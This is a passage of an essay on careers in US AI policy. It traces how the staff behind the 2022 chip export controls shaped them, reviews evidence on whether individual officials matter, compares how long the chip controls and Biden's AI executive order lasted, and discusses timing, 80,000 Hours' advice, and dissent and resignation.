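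Forceful government action can also fail because it targets the wrong problem. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI policy in the US government*, gives the example of the opioid laws Congress passed in 2016 and 2018. They dealt mainly with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 because the danger had moved to illegally made fentanyl. AI changes faster than the drug market, so a rule written for this year's models could easily become outdated too.

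### Whether staff change the decisions

Presidents and ministers make the biggest decisions, but the history of the chip controls suggests that staff did much more than write them down.

Several of the people responsible had worked out the policy before they joined the government. McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended export controls to Congress in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan had co-written reports on the subject at CSET, which Jason Matheny then led. By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration, where they and other CSET alumni worked across the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A former Commerce Department official told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in".

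According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that interviewed former officials, the council's technology staff had settled their approach by the summer of 2021 in an internal paper, which cabinet-level officials approved. A first set of controls was ready by late 2021. The Treasury then led the resistance, with some support from Commerce and the US Trade Representative. Treasury officials thought that China would catch up anyway, and that the United States would have more leverage if China kept depending on American technology. Biden sided with the council's staff. In August 2022, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after a visit by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and one official said this "enabled us to pull the trigger".

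The staff did not control Biden's choice or the crisis over Taiwan, but the crisis could speed up the policy only because someone had already finished a plan.

Some tightening would probably have happened whoever held the posts. The first Trump administration had already used the legal device in 2020 to stop foreign factories from supplying the Chinese company Huawei with chips made using American technology, and members of both parties supported a tough line. It is harder to tell whether a different team would have produced a similar plan.

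It might have been much milder, though. When officials updated the controls in 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to one that the rest of the administration wanted to ban, according to The Wire China. Staff who shared Commerce's view could have written a weaker rule in 2022. They could also have acted later, since the controls came out a month before ChatGPT, when few people outside the AI companies expected computing power to matter so much. The team probably made the controls earlier and broader than they would otherwise have been. If the Treasury was right about China, that did harm.

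### Whether the replacement would do as well

Economists have measured how much individual officials matter in jobs whose output is easy to count. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) analysed 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies, comparing the prices that different buyers paid for the same narrowly defined goods. Many procurement officers worked for several bodies, and many bodies used several officers, so the researchers could separate the two effects. Together, officers and bodies accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, with about half of that due to each.

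Best and colleagues also found that a policy's results depended on who carried it out. Russia gave domestic goods an advantage in some auctions. This reduced prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of officials ran the auctions, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. The difference was probably because the least effective officials had been attracting too few bidders.

Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, followed managers as they moved between Italian social security offices. She measured how many benefit claims each office processed per worker, giving difficult claims more weight. Replacing an average manager with one better than about five-sixths of the others (one standard deviation above average) raised an office's productivity by 10%, mainly because older employees retired when a stronger manager arrived and the office did the same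 work with fewer people. Managers explained only 9% of the variation in productivity, while lasting features of the offices explained about three times as much.

The evidence from hospitals conflicts. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) reports that hospital deaths fell by 8% after Chile began to choose the heads of its public hospitals by competition and pay them better. The gains came from hospitals that recruited better managers. But Fenizia cites research by Janke and colleagues that found chief executives of large public hospitals in the United Kingdom did not systematically improve a combined index of performance. The index may have missed what the executives changed, or they may have had too little power to change much.

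*Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025) found that after Italy capped top public salaries in 2014, the affected managers became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and the most productive were especially likely to go. The productivity of public management fell by about 2%, so the government evidently did not replace them with equally good people.

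These results are strong evidence that officials are not interchangeable, but they apply only partly to AI policy. Everyone agrees that a buyer who pays less for the same printer has done better, but the Treasury and the National Security Council disagreed about what a good chip rule would achieve. A policy adviser also contributes to only a few decisions, alongside many colleagues, whereas a procurement officer runs many auctions. An adviser's average effect is therefore probably smaller and much more variable.

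The studies also compare officials with each other, but a candidate needs to know how they compare with the next-best applicant. Suppose that applicants' abilities follow a bell curve and the agency always picks the best one. With 100 applicants, the best is on average about 0.36 standard deviations better than the runner-up and, at the rate Fenizia found, would raise productivity by about 4% more. With two applicants, the average gap is about 1.1 standard deviations, which would raise productivity by about 11% more.

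A strong generalist who beats a hundred similar people to a popular post adds fairly little, because the runner-up would probably have done the job about as well. A chip designer may add a lot by applying to an office that no other chip designer has considered. Agencies often fail to pick the best applicant, which makes the difference between the person hired and the next candidate harder to predict. Experience also matters, as David Lewis found for American bureau chiefs, so a talented newcomer may at first do worse than the person they replace.

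### What survived of two AI policies

A new president can undo an official's work. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, oversaw the work on it, and Ben Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

| | Chip controls, October 2022 | AI executive order, October 2023 |
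|---|---|---|
| Who acted | National Security Council staff led; Commerce issued the rule | White House staff led; many agencies carried out the tasks |
| Legal form | Regulation | Presidential order |
| What the Trump administration ended | The presumption against selling China chips at the level of Nvidia's H200 | The whole order, including the duty to report on very large training runs |
| What remained in December 2026 | Licence requirements for advanced chips, extended to remote access | A testing centre with a new name and mission; chief AI officers in agencies |

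The executive order lost its legal force in a day, but some of what officials did under it or alongside it continued in other forms. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute within days of the order, and the Trump administration kept it in altered form as CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026. The Office of Management and Budget reissued the requirement for chief AI officers in April 2025. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was also the order's reporting threshold. The order's policies lasted better than the jobs of the specialists whom agencies recruited under it, because of the dismissals of 2025.

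The chip controls lasted better, though the Trump administration loosened them. It blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then reversed the decision within months. In January 2026 it let officials consider exports to China case by case for chips that score below 21,000 on the bureau's performance measure and have limited memory speed, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. The change let exporters apply to sell Chinese companies a better chip than the H100, which Biden's officials had hurried to restrict a little over three years earlier, before those companies could get it.

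Other parts of the policy stayed in place or expanded. For instance, the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dates from 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The November 2026 rule on remote access also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster.

Legal form explains some of the difference between the two policies. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, whereas relaxing a regulation usually takes another regulation. But the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was also a regulation, and the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it four months later with an announcement. Biden's officials had issued it in their last days in office, and Nvidia attacked it publicly. The 2022 controls, by contrast, had support from both parties and built on earlier action by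 Trump's own officials. An official who wants a policy to last should probably spend as much effort on finding supporters in the other party as on legal drafting.

A policy can also matter even if it doesn't last. Chinese companies spent years with fewer advanced chips than they wanted, and they can't get that time back even with a later licence.

### Getting there in time

Governments may make important decisions about AI before a newcomer has any say in them. 80,000 Hours uses the term "policy window" for a short period in which an event makes a change possible, such as the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An official who starts learning the subject when the window opens will usually be too late. Even the well-prepared team behind the chip controls needed more than 20 months from Biden's inauguration to introduce them.

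If the most important decisions come in the next three to five years, someone who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will miss most of them, because they will finish in 2032 and may then wait months for a post and a clearance. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests shorter or part-time master's degrees, fellowships such as Horizon's, and jobs with members of Congress, which often require only a bachelor's degree. Its *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) repeats the advice to avoid long prerequisites. Even on a faster route such as Horizon's, someone who missed the 2026 deadline won't start in a host office until summer 2028 if the fellowship keeps its current timetable.

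How much weight to give speed depends on a guess about when important decisions will be made. Suppose a fellowship leads to a modest post in 18 months, and a doctorate leads in six years to a post with three times the influence. If only one decision matters, the doctorate is better only if the chance that the decision will still be open in six years is more than one in three. In practice the chance would have to be higher, because the fellow will also have gained seniority by then.

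Jobs outside AI can be worth having even if timelines are short. McGuire was a career civil servant for about ten years and worked on nuclear arms control, including negotiations with Russia, before moving to technology. That experience was useful when the White House needed someone who could design controls on a strategic technology.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours thinks that working on AI policy in the US government may be the best way for people suited to it to have a social impact. Its main argument is that policies are often harder to carry out than to think of, and that only people in government can carry them out. The evidence from the Russian auctions gives this argument some support.

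However, it generally doesn't recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who already have relevant experience outside government. It rates political appointments as more influential than career posts, though they almost always require ties to the president's party.

This caution seems right for someone who wants to influence AI policy within a few years. It fits less well with the same review's claim that even fairly junior staff can make a big difference because decision-makers defer to experts. Both can be true if the junior person works directly for a decision-maker. An assistant to a senator who is writing an AI bill may have more influence than an agency analyst with the same salary and four supervisors.

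80,000 Hours also warns that government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other jobs in AI governance. An official could:

- tie AI safety to one political camp, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss
- give the impression that the government has the risks under control when it doesn't
- hold back technology that would have been very beneficial

In its review of national security careers, summarised in *Earning to give*, 80,000 Hours adds the risk of lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI, which is similar to the worry about complicity in defence work. It suggests ruling out actions that could do great damage, learning from experienced people, and staying ready to change course.

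80,000 Hours judges careers mainly by how much they might reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It sees it as a drawback that most government colleagues have other priorities. Someone who cares more about privacy, jobs or economic growth might see those colleagues as a useful check, and would rank the loss of beneficial technology as the most serious harm. The practical details also need checking, because the review still lists the Presidential Management Fellowship, which no longer exists, as a way into government. 80,000 Hours warns that specific advice about agencies and roles goes out of date quickly.

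### Dissent and resignation

Officials can also have influence by opposing a policy. The Treasury lost the main argument over the chip controls, but its objections helped to delay them by most of a year. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the debate also led to a more cautious start, with annual updates.

The Treasury could do this because the White House wanted agreement between departments before it acted. A single analyst has much less leverage. An analyst's objection matters most when it is made in writing before a decision and offers an alternative that a supervisor could adopt. Objecting can also be risky. Trump dismissed David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, in April 2025 after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer, and the administration later closed Feith's directorate. Many of the officials who spoke to The Wire China did so anonymously,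 some for fear of reprisals. Career officials in Schedule Policy/Career have little more protection than Feith had.

An official who resigns gives up any future influence in the post and lets the leadership choose a successor. If the successor agrees with the leadership, a quiet resignation may make the disputed policy easier to carry out. Resignations can also weaken an office unintentionally. Di Porto and colleagues found that when Italian managers left, their co-workers became more likely to leave too, especially the best ones. By September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had lost at least 30% of its export-control policy and licensing staff to cuts and resignations. Licence approvals became very slow, which kept some chips from Chinese buyers for a time, but work on a long-term strategy slowed too. One former official compared the wider loss of expertise to building "a nonproliferation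 regime with no physicists".

A public resignation can have more influence if the official has new information, people believe them, and Congress or a court can act on it. In national security, secrecy often prevents this because former officials still can't reveal the classified facts that would explain why they left.

Former officials can keep arguing publicly about policy. After leaving government, McGuire described the cloud loophole and Khan criticised proposals to sell China weakened versions of newer chips. The administration relaxed the chip rules in January 2026 anyway, then restricted remote access in November. McGuire's criticism may have helped bring about the November rule, but the House had already passed a bill on the subject and the Megaspeed scandal had embarrassed the administration, so the administration might have issued the rule without it.

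An official who might one day need to object or resign can prepare by deciding, before taking the post, which orders they would refuse, and by keeping enough savings to live on for several months without a salary. Being able to afford to leave also makes it easier to speak up while still in the post.
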